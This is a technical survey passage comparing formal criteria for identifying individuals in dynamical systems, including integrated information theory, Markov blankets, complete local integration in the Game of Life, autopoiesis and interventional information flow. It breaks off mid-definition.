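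Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Integrated Information*, expect such ties to be extremely rare in physical systems, where connections vary in strength. Hanson and Walker argue that ties become more common as systems grow, because the number of groups grows as n! and the number of possible values only as n⁴. Both counts are wrong, because a system of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 groups, and n equal portions of probability can be spread over n states in far more than the n² ways they assume. Their argument therefore does not show that ties are common in brains or cells. But the yeast model gives every connection a strength of +1 or −1, and such symmetry produces ties. The problem is most serious, then, for the simplified models that supply most of the theory's evidence.

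The 2023 version avoids this problem when drawing borders, because φ_s does not depend on the groups that individual mechanisms affect. If two cause or effect states tie, one takes the state that gives the higher φ_s. Overlapping sets can still tie for the highest score. Albantakis and colleagues then skip the tied sets and choose the set with the next highest unique score, so a set can become a complex even though the tied sets scored higher.

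### The cost of the search

A system of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 candidate sets, or 255 for eight units, and each set can be cut in many ways. By the 2023 definition, there are about 680,000 ways to divide all eight units into parts and choose which signals to sever, though some amount to the same cut. The yeast study used an approximation to reduce the number of cuts. Hanson and Walker, who also had to follow every tie, could analyse only the smallest of the yeast study's three sets.

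The current version makes the search for borders less computationally demanding, because one can calculate φ_s without first working out all the causes and effects within each candidate. One can also discard any candidate whose parts do not all influence one another, directly or through other units. But the number of candidates still doubles with every added unit. Marshall and colleagues also note that the method needs either a reliable model of how the units interact or extensive data from interventions, and few biological systems have either.

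## Individuals as what lies behind a Markov blanket

The tests described so far measure how strongly a candidate's parts depend on one another, or how much information it carries forward. Karl Friston instead identifies an individual by its boundary. A cell's interior and its surroundings affect each other only through the membrane, so it seems that someone who knew the membrane's state would learn nothing more about the interior by examining the surroundings. A layer of variables with this property is a Markov blanket, a term Judea Pearl introduced for networks of random variables. For Friston, an individual is a set of variables together with its Markov blanket.

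### Inside, outside and in between

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divides the variables of a system into four kinds:

- Internal variables belong to the individual and lie behind the blanket.
- Sensory variables are the part of the blanket that external variables influence and internal variables do not.
- Active variables are the part of the blanket that internal variables influence and external variables do not.
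- External variables are everything else.

The blanket has to satisfy

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

In other words, the conditional mutual information between inside and outside, given the blanket, is zero. This condition is weaker than informational closure, because a blanket may let any amount of influence through. In a Bayesian network without loops, the arrows determine a blanket, which consists of the inside's parents (the variables that influence it), its children (the variables it influences), and the children's other parents. These other parents must be included because knowing a child's value can make its parents dependent, as in the XOR example.

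In the chain V1 → V2 → V3 → V4 → V5, suppose V1 is a fair bit and each later variable copies its predecessor correctly with probability 0.9. V3 is the inside, V2 the sensory variable and V4 the active one. V1 shares 0.32 bits with V3, all of which pass through V2. V2 and V4 together form a blanket. If both are 1, for example, V3 is 1 with probability 0.988, whatever V1 and V5 are. V2 alone is not a blanket, because V5 still gives information about V3 once V2 is known. If V2 is 1, V3 is 1 with probability 0.9, and learning that V5 is also 1 raises this to 0.976.

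### A soup of 128 particles

Friston argued that boundaries of this kind are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances, and he ran a simulation to support the claim. It contained 128 particles, each with a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" quantities that fluctuated chaotically. Particles less than one unit apart influenced one another's chemistry, except that a randomly chosen third could not influence the chemistry of any other particle. Particles repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly if their chemical states matched, while a general pull towards the centre kept them together.

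After 2,048 simulated seconds, he recorded which particles had interacted during the last 256. This gave an interaction matrix A, whose entry in row j and column i is 1 if particle i influences particle j. From it he built the blanket matrix

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. In column i, the first term marks the children of particle i, the second its parents, and the third the other parents of its children.

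The principal eigenvector of B gives each particle a score, which is high if the particle has many links to other high-scoring particles. Friston took the eight highest-scoring particles as the inside and used B to find their blanket, which contains 38 particles. The remaining 82 are outside.

The internal particles formed a small loop, with the active particles around them and the sensory ones further out. The particles that could not influence others all ended up at the edge of the soup, and none was inside in any run. Friston found that chemical fluctuations in the internal particles predicted the movements of some external particles. For five of the 82 external particles, the predictions were better than the best result he got after reversing the external record in time. The best-predicted particle was the one furthest away. When he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from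 influencing their neighbours' chemistry, the arrangement broke up within 512 seconds in each case, but it held together without this change.

This is weaker evidence for a boundary than it looks, because B gives a blanket for any eight particles, and Friston chose the number eight himself. The damage experiments are more persuasive because they show that the arrangement depends on its parts, although he did not try the same damage on a different group of particles. He also inferred the blanket from the interactions without checking that inside and outside were statistically independent given the blanket, an omission that turned out to matter.

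### Couplings and statistics come apart

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that Friston and his collaborators had used "Markov blanket" for two conditions, neither of which implies the other. The dynamical condition is that internal and external variables do not influence each other directly. The statistical condition is that, in the system's long-run probabilities, internal and external variables are independent given the blanket's present values.

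For example, suppose the blanket is a single bit set by a fair coin toss at every step, and an internal bit and an external bit each copy its previous value. These two bits never influence each other, but they are always equal. The blanket's present value is independent of theirs, so they still share 1 bit of information given the blanket, and fail the statistical condition. In the four-cell system, left and right each determine the other's next value, but they meet the condition even without a blanket because they are independent at any one moment.

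The counterexamples in the critique are continuous systems with one variable of each kind. In the first, every variable drifts back towards zero while subject to random noise, and every influence the dynamical condition permits has a strength of −2/3. The published matrices imply that a correlation of about 0.15 remains between inside and outside after conditioning on both blanket variables. In the second, Biehl and colleagues added weak direct influences across the boundary and tuned them until the remaining correlation vanished.

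Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to an earlier version of the critique and accepted this point as generally true. They answered that the theory defines a thing, by stipulation, as something with a blanket, and applies only where both conditions hold. They conceded that early papers had not made this explicit. The reply makes the theory consistent, but it means we can no longer infer boundaries from local forces alone, so someone who finds a membrane has to check whether it is also a statistical blanket.

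If the noise is equal everywhere, symmetrical influences guarantee both conditions. But external variables do not influence active ones, so under symmetry active variables can't influence external ones either. By the same reasoning, sensory variables can't influence internal ones directly. This leaves a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. Biehl and colleagues derive such a chain from one of the theory's stronger assumptions, and they doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still the right words. Friston and colleagues think the arrangement may be very common where forces are short-range, and compare it to a cell whose surface lies over an inner skeleton.

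### How rare exact blankets are

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often a system without direct influence across the boundary also has a statistical blanket. They studied very simple noisy systems, in which variables pull weakly on one another in proportion to their values. To a first approximation, the blanket is there. The next correction leaves a dependence between an external variable y and an internal variable x, proportional to

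Σ (influence of b on y) × (influence of b on x)

where the sum runs over the blanket variables b. The invented example works the same way: a blanket variable that drives both sides leaves a trace in each, and then its own value changes.

At this level of approximation, the dependence disappears if the products cancel or if no blanket variable drives both sides. No blanket variable does so in a one-way loop from external to sensory to internal to active and back to external. With stronger couplings, even this loop generally has no exact blanket. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that exact blankets need very particular parameter values, and that the asymmetries between an organism and its environment make such blankets unlikely in living things.

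The definition requires exact independence. With one variable of each kind, and every permitted influence a tenth as strong as the pull that returns a variable to rest, their formula gives a leftover correlation of only about 0.005. A biologist would be unlikely to reject a boundary over a correlation that small, but an approximate test needs a tolerance, and the definition doesn't include one.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived the conditions under which missing interactions produce a blanket. They argue that whether systems meeting these conditions are rare depends on which systems one expects to encounter. If each part of a large system interacts with only a few neighbours, most of the terms that could prevent a blanket are zero. They left it to later work to determine whether realistic models are this sparse. Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues were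 more confident in *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023). They cite results according to which the probability of finding a blanket, at least approximately, tends to one as a sparsely connected system grows, and they conclude that essentially all physical systems have blankets.

Another reply is to condition on the blanket's whole path. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, granted that much of the criticism was mathematically correct and conjectured that a theory about whole paths would escape it. In the invented example, the blanket's path reveals both copies, so the inside and outside share no further information once that path is known. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, give the general reason. A blanket whose whole path is known acts as a known force on two separate systems, which are independent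 because they do not interact directly, provided the noise in each is independent.

I find this a good answer to the objection about rarity, though it makes the opposite objection worse.

### Too many blankets

In a one-row automaton where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, a single cell at a single step has a blanket of ten cells: the three at the previous step that influence it, the three at the next step that it influences, and the four others at its own step that also influence those last three. Every other cell has such a blanket too, whatever the automaton is doing. Beck and Ramstead accept that the definition is too broad to be useful by itself, and that a blanket shows only one possible way of dividing a system in two. They attribute a version of this objection to *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg and colleagues, 2022), which they say also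 argues that identifying a blanket depends on substantial modelling decisions.

Having many blankets in one system is partly an advantage, because it allows individuals to be nested. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, describe living things as blankets within blankets, so a cell and the animal it belongs to can both be individuals. The exclusion rule of integrated information theory forbids this. But arbitrary groups of variables can satisfy the blanket condition as easily as cells do. Friston recognized this problem in 2013, writing that there are probably uncountably many blankets in the universe. He conjectured that the blankets of living things have unusually low entropy, but noted that a petrified stone has low entropy too.

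Later work often required the blanket to consist of the same elements at all times. Beck and Ramstead consider this too strict because it excludes a flame, which constantly replaces its matter (Friston had said that a candle flame cannot have a blanket). They also consider it too lax because it accepts any segment of an unlit fuse.

### Letting the boundary move

Their own method allows the boundary to move and uses simplicity to choose among the many candidates. The data are measurements of small elements, such as particles or points along a fuse. At each time, every element has one of three labels: object, boundary or environment. Three large-scale variables, z for the object, b for the boundary and s for the environment, summarise what the elements with each label are doing. An element's measurements depend only on the variable that matches its label. The large-scale variables change according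 to

(s′, b′, z′) = A(s, b, z) + constant + noise

where zeros in the matrix A prevent s and z from influencing each other directly. Labels can change from one step to the next, but never straight from object to environment or back, so an element that leaves the object has to pass through the boundary. In the general model, b controls how likely these changes are. The version that Beck and Ramstead tested uses probabilities that do not depend on b.

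The algorithm estimates the labels from the large-scale variables, then the large-scale variables from the labels, then the rules governing both, and repeats. Each result gets a score that is higher for a better fit and lower for greater complexity. The researchers ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and reported the run with the highest score.

The first system was a Newton's cradle with five hanging balls. An older method with fixed labels always picked out an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment, and balls joined the boundary only briefly, during collisions. In the second most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and a swinging ball counted as object on one side of the cradle and environment on the other.

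On a simulated burning fuse, the best solution labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary. The object disappeared when the flame went out. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead. In a simulation of particles that assemble into a cell-like structure, the algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: the initial disorder, an early and a late form of the membrane, and a loose and a tight form of the nucleus.

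The remaining system was the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point moves chaotically between two regions. The algorithm labeled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a phase transition, which is reasonable but has little to do with individuality. There is only one point to label, so the labels sort its phases and do not group variables.

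The flame is the strongest result, because it shows that a blanket need not stay with the same matter. The method gives less support to the claim that blankets identify individuals, because the model requires every solution to have a blanket. The researchers compared runs of this model with each other, not with a model that lacks the requirement, and chose among them by simplicity. They say that the labels have no metaphysical significance and are good if they help with prediction and compression. But they also say that this version is unreliable for prediction, because it treats non-linear effects as noise and its labels soon become uninformative without new data.

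In *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, Biehl and Virgo (2026) list this method alongside complete local integration and the proposals of Balduzzi and of Krakauer and colleagues. They note that none of these methods describes how the individuals it finds react with one another, as a chemistry does for molecules.

### Building a blanket instead of finding one

Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed another repair in *Causal blankets* (2020), which constructs the blanket from the histories of two processes, a system and its environment. The sensory variable keeps only the differences in the environment's past that affect the system's future, and the active variable does the same in the other direction. For example, if two external bits affect a system only through whether they agree, the sensory variable is a single bit that records agreement, even though none of the original variables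 is that bit.

Causal blankets do not require a long-run steady state, so they avoid much of the dispute about exact blankets. But every pair of processes has a causal blanket, and the analyst has to divide system from environment before constructing it. The causal blanket therefore describes how the two interact across a boundary the analyst has already chosen.

### A boundary around two unrelated things

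None of these repairs requires the variables inside a blanket to depend on one another. For example, two independent chains could each run from an external variable through a blanket variable to an internal one. Each external variable is a fair bit, and each later variable copies the one before it correctly nine times in ten. The two blanket variables separate the two internal variables from the external ones, so the boundary test accepts the internal pair as one individual.

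The pair fails the tests of both complete local integration and integrated information theory, with or without the two blanket variables, because dividing it between the unconnected chains loses no information.

The two tests also disagree in the opposite direction, because an ι-entity can extend across a Markov blanket. In the chain of five variables, the pattern in which all five are 1 has a complete local integration of log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, so the whole chain is one ι-entity. The blanket around V3 does not affect this result, since variables that are independent given the blanket can still make one another more probable.

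Requiring both a blanket and an integrated interior would exclude the unrelated pair, but it would not settle where an individual ends. Every unbroken stretch of two or three variables in the middle of the chain would meet both requirements, because its neighbours form a blanket and the pattern in which all the stretch's variables are 1 is an ι-entity.

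## Whether a test can follow an individual that moves and changes its parts

A bacterium swims about, takes in molecules and gives off others, so a test meant to find bacteria in a simulated world must allow for changes in an individual's position and parts. Biehl and colleagues required this when they first proposed complete local integration. They also required that a test allow the same kind of individual to appear somewhere else, or not at all, if the world had started differently.

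### A bacterium in two simulations

Suppose a particle simulation of the biosphere is detailed enough to contain bacteria. Its variables are the position and velocity of each particle. Metabolism is a problem because it changes which particles make up a bacterium. If we list a bacterium's particles at noon, by evening many of them will be adrift in the water, and the list will omit those the bacterium has absorbed since. Swimming doesn't cause this trouble, since it only changes the values of the same variables.

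If the simulation works with fields, its variables are the concentrations of chemicals at each point in space. Swimming then causes the problem, because the points that were inside the bacterium at noon may contain only water by evening. Biehl and colleagues call this the problem of motility. In his thesis, Biehl treats both problems as a single one, in which different variables make up the same thing at different times. This happens with a glider but not with a block, which is a square of four live cells that stays in place.

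Relabelling the variables does not always remove the problem. If every glider moved the same way, we could rename the cells at each step so that gliders stood still. But a glider may cross a cell in one history and a block may occupy the same cell in another, and no single renaming keeps both in place.

The last requirement is to allow for counterfactual variation, meaning that an individual may occupy different variables in different possible histories. If the simulation starts with the continents slightly shifted, it should still produce bacteria, but the variables that made up a bacterium in the original run may belong to seawater. Nobody can observe other histories of the real biosphere, so Biehl argues from the symmetry of physical laws. If two otherwise identical aquariums each contain a fish in a different place, either fish could have been where the other is.

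Biehl's principle is that a definition of entities must not rule out anything that some agents do. A test can fail this requirement, but passing it is little evidence in the test's favour, because a definition that counts every pattern as an entity would also pass easily. Biehl mentions that definition and sets it aside.

### Fixed variables and patterns

Krakauer and colleagues decide at each time step which variables belong to the individual, so their method can follow a bacterium that moves or exchanges molecules. Biehl and colleagues accept this but object that the measures average over all histories, so the variables chosen for each time step are the same in every history.

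In an invented example, a token is in the middle of a row at step 1 with probability ½. If it is there, a coin toss decides whether it moves left or right, and it moves one place in that direction at each of the next two steps. The pattern of a token that starts in the middle and goes right has probability ¼. Its weakest division separates the starting position from the other two and gives 1 bit, so the pattern is an ι-entity. When the token goes left, an equally integrated pattern occupies different variables at steps 2 and 3. The middle place at step 1 has 0.31 bits of mutual information with the place on its right at step 2, and the same amount with the place on its left. Mutual information is an average over outcomes, so it gives no reason to include one side and leave out the other.

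Recalculating the averages from the present state, once it is clear which way the token went, gives an organismal measure A* of zero, because the token's next position is then certain and has no entropy.

Testing patterns also has a weakness here, because the test can follow the token but does not single out its path. When the token goes right, the places on the left are empty, and they are more likely to be empty because the token is on the right. The complete history, including its empty places, is therefore also an ι-entity, with a complete local integration (CLI) of 0.42 bits.

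Integrated information theory scores sets of units in their current state, so a complex can contain different units at different moments and in different histories. The theory has no rule for which complex at the next moment continues the present one. Biehl considers fixing this with a method by Erik Hoel and colleagues that groups variables from several time steps into larger units. One can then look for complexes among those units. In the four-cell system, such a unit might join the left place at step 1 with the right place at step 2, which suits something that crosses from left to right. But these groupings hold for all histories, so no complex could contain the left place at both steps without also containing the right place at step 2. A grouping chosen to follow something that crosses in one history would therefore prevent the method from finding something that stays on the left in another.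 Balduzzi's groupings avoid this problem because they can differ from history to history.

Friston's simulation recalculates the interactions between particles as they move, so the set of particles inside the Markov blanket can change. Biehl and colleagues accept that this handles metabolism, but they are unsure whether it handles motility in a field model, where the same places always influence one another. Biehl's thesis adds that Friston always selects eight internal particles, so every history contains exactly one individual at every moment. If the links within one cluster weaken while those within another strengthen, the internal set can jump from the first cluster to the second, and the method still treats it as the same individual. Beck and Ramstead's moving labels prevent such a jump in a single step, because an element has to pass through the boundary.

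Biehl and colleagues also argue that complete local integration can follow an individual as its parts change. Before a bacterium absorbs a molecule, it lacks that molecule, so an exchange is more probable than no change. A pattern that follows the exchange should therefore score higher than one that stays with the old molecules. They looked for signs of this in the Game of Life.

### Three experiments on a 4 × 4 board

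They used a 16-cell board whose opposite edges are joined, and treated all 65,536 starting boards as equally likely. They examined only steps 8, 9 and 10, because earlier patterns are often short-lived and hard to interpret. They calculated only the specific local integration (SLI) for the finest partition, in which each cell is its own block, instead of CLI.

The first experiment compared all the different histories of the whole board. The second used a history with a moving shape and tried every way of selecting 14 of the 16 cells at each step. The third moved the starting board of that history down by one cell, then scored both the selection that had scored highest in the second experiment and the same selection moved down by one cell.

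| Pattern over steps 8 to 10 | SLI, finest partition |
|---|---|
| Blank board | 4.9 |
| The two highest-scoring whole boards | 81.9 and 85.4 |
| Whole board with the moving shape | 55.0 |
| Lowest-scoring selection of 14 cells per step | 32.5 |
| Highest-scoring selection of 14 cells per step | 54.4 |
| Shifted history, original selection | 39.8 |
| Shifted history, shifted selection | 54.4 |

Biehl and colleagues conclude that high-scoring patterns consist of different cells as the shape moves, and also when the history is different. They interpret this to mean that the measure allows for metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation.

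A simpler explanation, that SLI largely counts live cells, fits the numbers just as well. For the finest partition, SLI is the summed surprise of the cells minus the surprise of the whole pattern. Every cell on this board has the same probability of being live at a given step, and many boards are blank by step 8, so a live cell is much more surprising than an empty one.

Each selection leaves out six cells, two at each step. The best selection scores 0.6 less than the whole board and the worst scores 22.5 less, which would fit if the best leaves out six empty cells and the worst leaves out six live ones. If so, a live cell adds about 3.65 more to the score than an empty one. In the shifted history, the original selection scores 14.6 less than the shifted one, which is four times 3.65, so it probably just leaves out four live cells. The return to 54.4 is no evidence either, because moving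 everything down by one cell doesn't change any probabilities on a board with joined edges.

Biehl and colleagues concede that counting live cells would also separate the blank board from the more interesting ones, but reply that their method is general and does not require specifying which colour to count. This is an advantage, but it does not show that the method can follow an individual.

Every ι-entity must have a positive value for the finest partition, but this condition excludes nothing in the second experiment, because the lowest value among the 120³ = 1,728,000 possible selections of cells is 32.5. The board is also so small that no two cells have more than one cell between them, so almost everything depends on everything else. The researchers had hoped to find well-known shapes such as the blinker, a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical. They called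 their results inconclusive for tracking structures relevant to agents, and planned to use larger boards.

### Which glider leaves a collision

When two gliders meet and one leaves, following an individual means deciding whether the departing glider is one of the original two. Several methods find gliders without answering this question. Cosma Shalizi and colleagues in 2006, and Joseph Lizier and colleagues in 2008, devised filters that give each cell a number based on information theory at each step. Lizier's can measure how much information is moving into a cell. Gliders stand out on a map of these numbers, even if the program contains no description of a glider.

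The filters give no rule for connecting highlighted cells from one step to the next. An observer can easily make the connection for a lone glider, but not for gliders that collide. Biehl considers treating all cells above some threshold as one entity, but this would often merge everything the filter highlights into one. The filters were designed to study how automata compute, not to track identity.

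Complete local integration needs no rule for matching one step with the next, because each candidate pattern already includes cells from different times. To find out whether an incoming glider survived, one would test the pattern made up of that glider and the departing one. *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* suggests that this test could in principle distinguish absorption from the creation of a new glider.

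Nobody seems to have tested this by computing CLI for a glider collision. A pattern of two gliders over three time steps, followed by one departing glider over three more, has 45 live cells. Finding the weakest division of that pattern would take about 10²¹ operations, even with dynamic programming.

A much simpler model suggests that the result might not settle the matter anyway. Suppose incoming gliders A and B each appear with probability 0.1, independently of each other, and a departing glider C appears exactly when both do. C then has probability 0.01. The pattern of A and C also has probability 0.01, so its SLI is

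log₂ [ 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01) ] ≈ 3.32 bits

The pattern of B and C has the same value, and so does the pattern of A, B and C at its weakest division. All three patterns are ι-entities, so the test supports the claims that A became C, that B became C and that the whole collision is one thing.

Comparing the scores does little to show which glider survived. If B appears with probability only 0.05, the score for B and C together rises to 4.32 bits, while the score for A and C stays at 3.32. Whenever C can arise only from this collision, the score for each incoming glider together with C equals that glider's surprise. The comparison would then favor the rarer glider as the survivor, whatever happened in the collision.

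Two gliders can both continue as one if objects are extended in time, as complete local integration assumes, because they can then share a later part, much as two roads can share a stretch. Biehl also thinks the success of relativity theory favours treating space and time alike. Endurantists deny that objects have parts in time, so they cannot explain the merger this way. If gliders A and B were both identical to the later glider C, they would have been identical to each other before they met.

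### Organisation that keeps renewing itself

Randall Beer defines a glider's identity differently, using Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. In this theory, a living thing is a network of processes that produces the parts it needs to continue. In the Game of Life, a process is what the rule does to one cell, given the states of that cell and its neighbours. Each process turns the cell on, turns it off, keeps it on or keeps it off, and the resulting state helps determine which processes occur at the next step.

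A glider's processes depend on one another in a closed network. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, published the complete network for the first time. It has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of the processes, 32 concern cells that the glider leaves behind, and no other process depends on them. The network includes the empty cells around the live ones, because a glider cannot move correctly unless those cells are empty. On this definition, a glider has 5 live cells and 17 empty ones, and it can take 16 forms, depending on its shape, orientation and handedness.

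The glider is the same glider as long as this closed organisation keeps recurring, whichever cells it occupies. Blocks and blinkers have their own closed organisations. The approach therefore meets all three demands. Researchers have worked it out in full for a glider, but nobody has yet done the same with complete local integration.

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer counts a glider as the same glider if it is still in one of its 16 forms at the next step. He tried all 2²⁴ possible states of the 24 cells surrounding a glider. They destroyed it in 99.57 per cent of cases for one of its two basic shapes and 99.87 per cent for the other. In the remaining cases the glider survived, sometimes facing another way, so a glider can bounce off something and remain the same glider.

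*An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (Beer, 2020) turned this into an explicit rule. A glider is the same as one at the previous step if it lies entirely within the earlier glider's light cone, the region the earlier glider can affect in one step. Beer used the rule to count how many gliders appeared, persisted and disappeared on boards filled at random. Almost all the gliders present by chance at the start were destroyed within one step, so nearly every glider at the next step was new.

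Under this rule, if there is even one step during a collision when the colliding cells form no glider, both gliders have ended and the one that leaves is new.

This may be too strict. As Biehl reports, Beer recognised that something whose closed organisation is disturbed or delayed, and then returns, loses its identity under his definition. Beer considered two ways around this:

- A thing might keep its identity as long as it could still recover its organisation. But a series of disturbances could take it further and further from that organisation, until it was no longer clear what defined it.
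- A thing might keep its identity as long as it had some closed organisation, even a new one. A blinker could then turn into a glider and still be the same individual.

Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, gives an example of a mild disturbance in the Game of Life. Two live cells appear in the normally empty boundary of a block, and one step later it is an ordinary block again. Few people would say that a new block had replaced the old one. Such recoveries seem to be uncommon in the Game of Life. In an experiment described in *Resilient Life* (2020), researchers disturbed many self-producing patterns and found that resilience was rare. But organisms recover from disturbances all the time, so a definition meant for them cannot treat recovery as an exception.

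Complete local integration avoids this difficulty because it does not require anything to recur. The later parts of an ι-entity need not resemble the earlier ones, so an individual could grow or change its form completely. Biehl compares this with Beer's suggestion that a blinker might become a glider, but Biehl's criterion is looser because neither stage would need a repeating organisation.

This looseness makes it hard to tell when an individual has died. If a glider crashes and leaves a characteristic arrangement of debris, the glider makes that debris more probable. Under complete local integration, the glider and its debris may therefore form a single ι-entity, just as the glider and its later stages may. Beer's definition can have the opposite problem, counting an individual as dead too early.

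### Movement as the shortest description

Biehl returned to the problem with Nathaniel Virgo in 2026. They describe changes in a system as if they were chemical reactions, rather than using complete local integration. The analyst specifies which patterns to look for, such as gliders, and then lists the transitions that may happen to them. The transitions chosen for each step must account for every specified pattern present before and after that step.

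If the list contains only creation and annihilation, a moving glider is described as disappearing at each step while a new one appears nearby. This description accounts for everything on the board but includes no movement. Biehl and Virgo therefore add movement, which takes a glider to any glider within its light cone at the next step. This shortens the description by replacing an annihilation and a creation with one movement.

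Biehl and Virgo then require that only one description use the fewest transitions. Gliders meet this requirement because two gliders never fit into the past or future light cone of a single glider, so there is never a choice about which glider moved where. Live cells do not meet it, because a cell becomes live when three of its neighbours were live, and any of the three could count as the one that moved there. If live cells may only stay in place, the shortest description is unique again. This matches how people talk about the Game of Life, since they often say that a live cell persists but rarely that it moves. Biehl and Virgo speculate that a unique shortest description is what convinces people that a glider is a moving object.

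This makes progress on one part of the problem by giving a reason, beyond convention, for treating the gliders at successive steps as one glider. But the analyst has to supply the patterns, whereas complete local integration was meant to find them. The results also depend on how the method looks for the patterns. In one version, it looks in every position, direction and handedness, so a glider counts once but a block counts eight times, because the block looks the same from all eight viewpoints at its position. Biehl and Virgo leave this as an open problem.

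They also leave merging and replication for later work, so they do not settle the collision. One could extend their method by treating the whole collision as a single update, with two gliders before it and one after. If the list of transitions contains only creation, annihilation and movement, two descriptions are equally short. Either A moves and B is annihilated, or B moves and A is annihilated. If the analyst adds a transition in which two gliders merge into one, that transition alone gives the shortest description, so the collision counts as a merger because the analyst put mergers on the list.

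## Whether observed dependence is enough or interventions are needed

Complete local integration (CLI) measures how much more probable the parts of a pattern make one another, whether one part acted on another or something else acted on both. The two cases can produce exactly the same probabilities.

### Two copies of a hidden coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and two bits, X and Y, each copy the result. Neither bit affects the other. Both are 1 with probability ½, while independence would give ¼, so the pattern in which both are 1 has a CLI of 1 bit. This pattern is an ι-entity, with the same CLI it would have if Y had copied X. Adding the coin to the pattern produces another ι-entity, but the pair without the coin is still an ι-entity.

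The starting probabilities can have the same effect. The two constant bits in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* start independently, and none of the eight ι-entities in each history includes both. Suppose instead that they always start equal, both 0 or both 1 with probability ½ each. All six variables then have the same value, and any two or more of them form an ι-entity. Each history then has 57 ι-entities, and 49 of them include both bits, although the rule is the same.

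The paper compares the starting probabilities, which the analyst chooses, to a boundary condition. Biehl made all starting states equally likely so that the examples would cover every trajectory the rule allows. This is a sensible convention, but what counts as an ι-entity still depends on the starting probabilities as well as the rule.

The result for the hidden coin is defensible because a common origin can be part of what makes something one thing. A person's two hands match mainly because they grew from the same fertilised egg, not because one hand keeps shaping the other. If objects extend in time, as CLI assumes, the coin and its copies could be a single branching object. Biehl's thesis also contains a more general argument for relying on probabilities. The dynamics that relate the system's parts to one another also generate the probabilities of all its histories, so these probabilities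 contain all the information about how patterns are related.

But two copies of a newspaper also have a common origin. Anyone who has read one knows what is in the other, yet tearing one leaves the other whole, and nobody counts them as one object. A test that accepts the hands because of their shared past must accept the newspapers too. Biehl's general argument doesn't remove this difficulty, because although the full set of probabilities may show that X and Y each depend only on the coin, CLI uses only the probability of a pattern and the probabilities of its parts.

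### Setting a variable from outside

To find out where a river's water goes, one can add a dye that does not occur in the river and look for it downstream. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, apply this idea to information. They rely on interventions as Judea Pearl defined them: one sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rules for all the others as they are. The information flow from X to Y is

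flow(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | set x) log₂ [ p(y | set x) / p*(y) ]

where the sums run over the values of X and Y, and p*(y) is the average of p(y | set x) over all values of X, weighted by p(x).

With the hidden coin, Y still copies the coin when someone sets X to 1. So p(y | set x) is ½ for every combination of values, the average is also ½, and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. If Y copies X instead, setting X to 1 makes Y certain to be 1. The average is still ½, so the flow is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

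| Mechanism | CLI of "both are 1" | Flow X → Y | Flow Y → X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy a hidden coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y copies X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X copies Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Interventions can also reveal an influence that observation misses. Ay and Polani add a variable Z, which is 1 when X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. Since X and Y copy the same coin, Z is always 0, and observing it gives no information about the coin. But if someone fixes Y, Z varies with the coin, and the flow from the coin to Z is 1 bit. No ι-entity can include Z, because separating a variable that never changes from the rest of a pattern gives a specific local integration (SLI) of zero.

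In another of their examples, two bits always have opposite values and both change at every step. This could happen because each bit copies the other or because each inverts itself. Both mechanisms produce the same histories if the pair always starts in one of its two opposite states. The flow between the bits is 1 bit when they copy each other and zero when they invert themselves, but CLI is the same for both.

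However, CLI does distinguish the two mechanisms when all four starting states are equally likely. The ι-entities cross from one place to the other if the bits copy each other, as in the four-cell system, and stay in place if each bit inverts itself. A uniform start therefore acts partly like an intervention, since it sets every variable at the first step independently of the rest. It can't remove a dependence that arises later, when two variables copy a third, so it doesn't solve the problem of the hidden coin.

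Information flow still depends partly on the observed probabilities, because it weights each setting of X by how often X has that value without intervention. If Y copies X but X is 1 nine times in ten, the flow falls to 0.47 bits, although Y still copies X exactly. Integrated information theory avoids this by giving all states equal weight. Flow also measures the influence of one chosen set of variables on another, so it doesn't determine which sets are individuals.

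### Lineages and the changes they carry

Doubrovinski's November 2026 account uses interventions to identify the individuals themselves. Doubrovinski proposed the main ideas and directed the work. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the theorems and wrote the text.

The account measures the information in a string of 0s and 1s by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program does much better than listing them. The conditional complexity of one string given another is the length of the shortest program that prints the first when given the second as input. If the two strings are identical, this is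 only a few bits, however long they are, because the program just prints its input. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

Doubrovinski applies the measure to windows in a deterministic cellular automaton. A window is any finite set of cells at one time step. An intervention replaces the contents of a window and lets the automaton run on. The definitions use a threshold of k bits:

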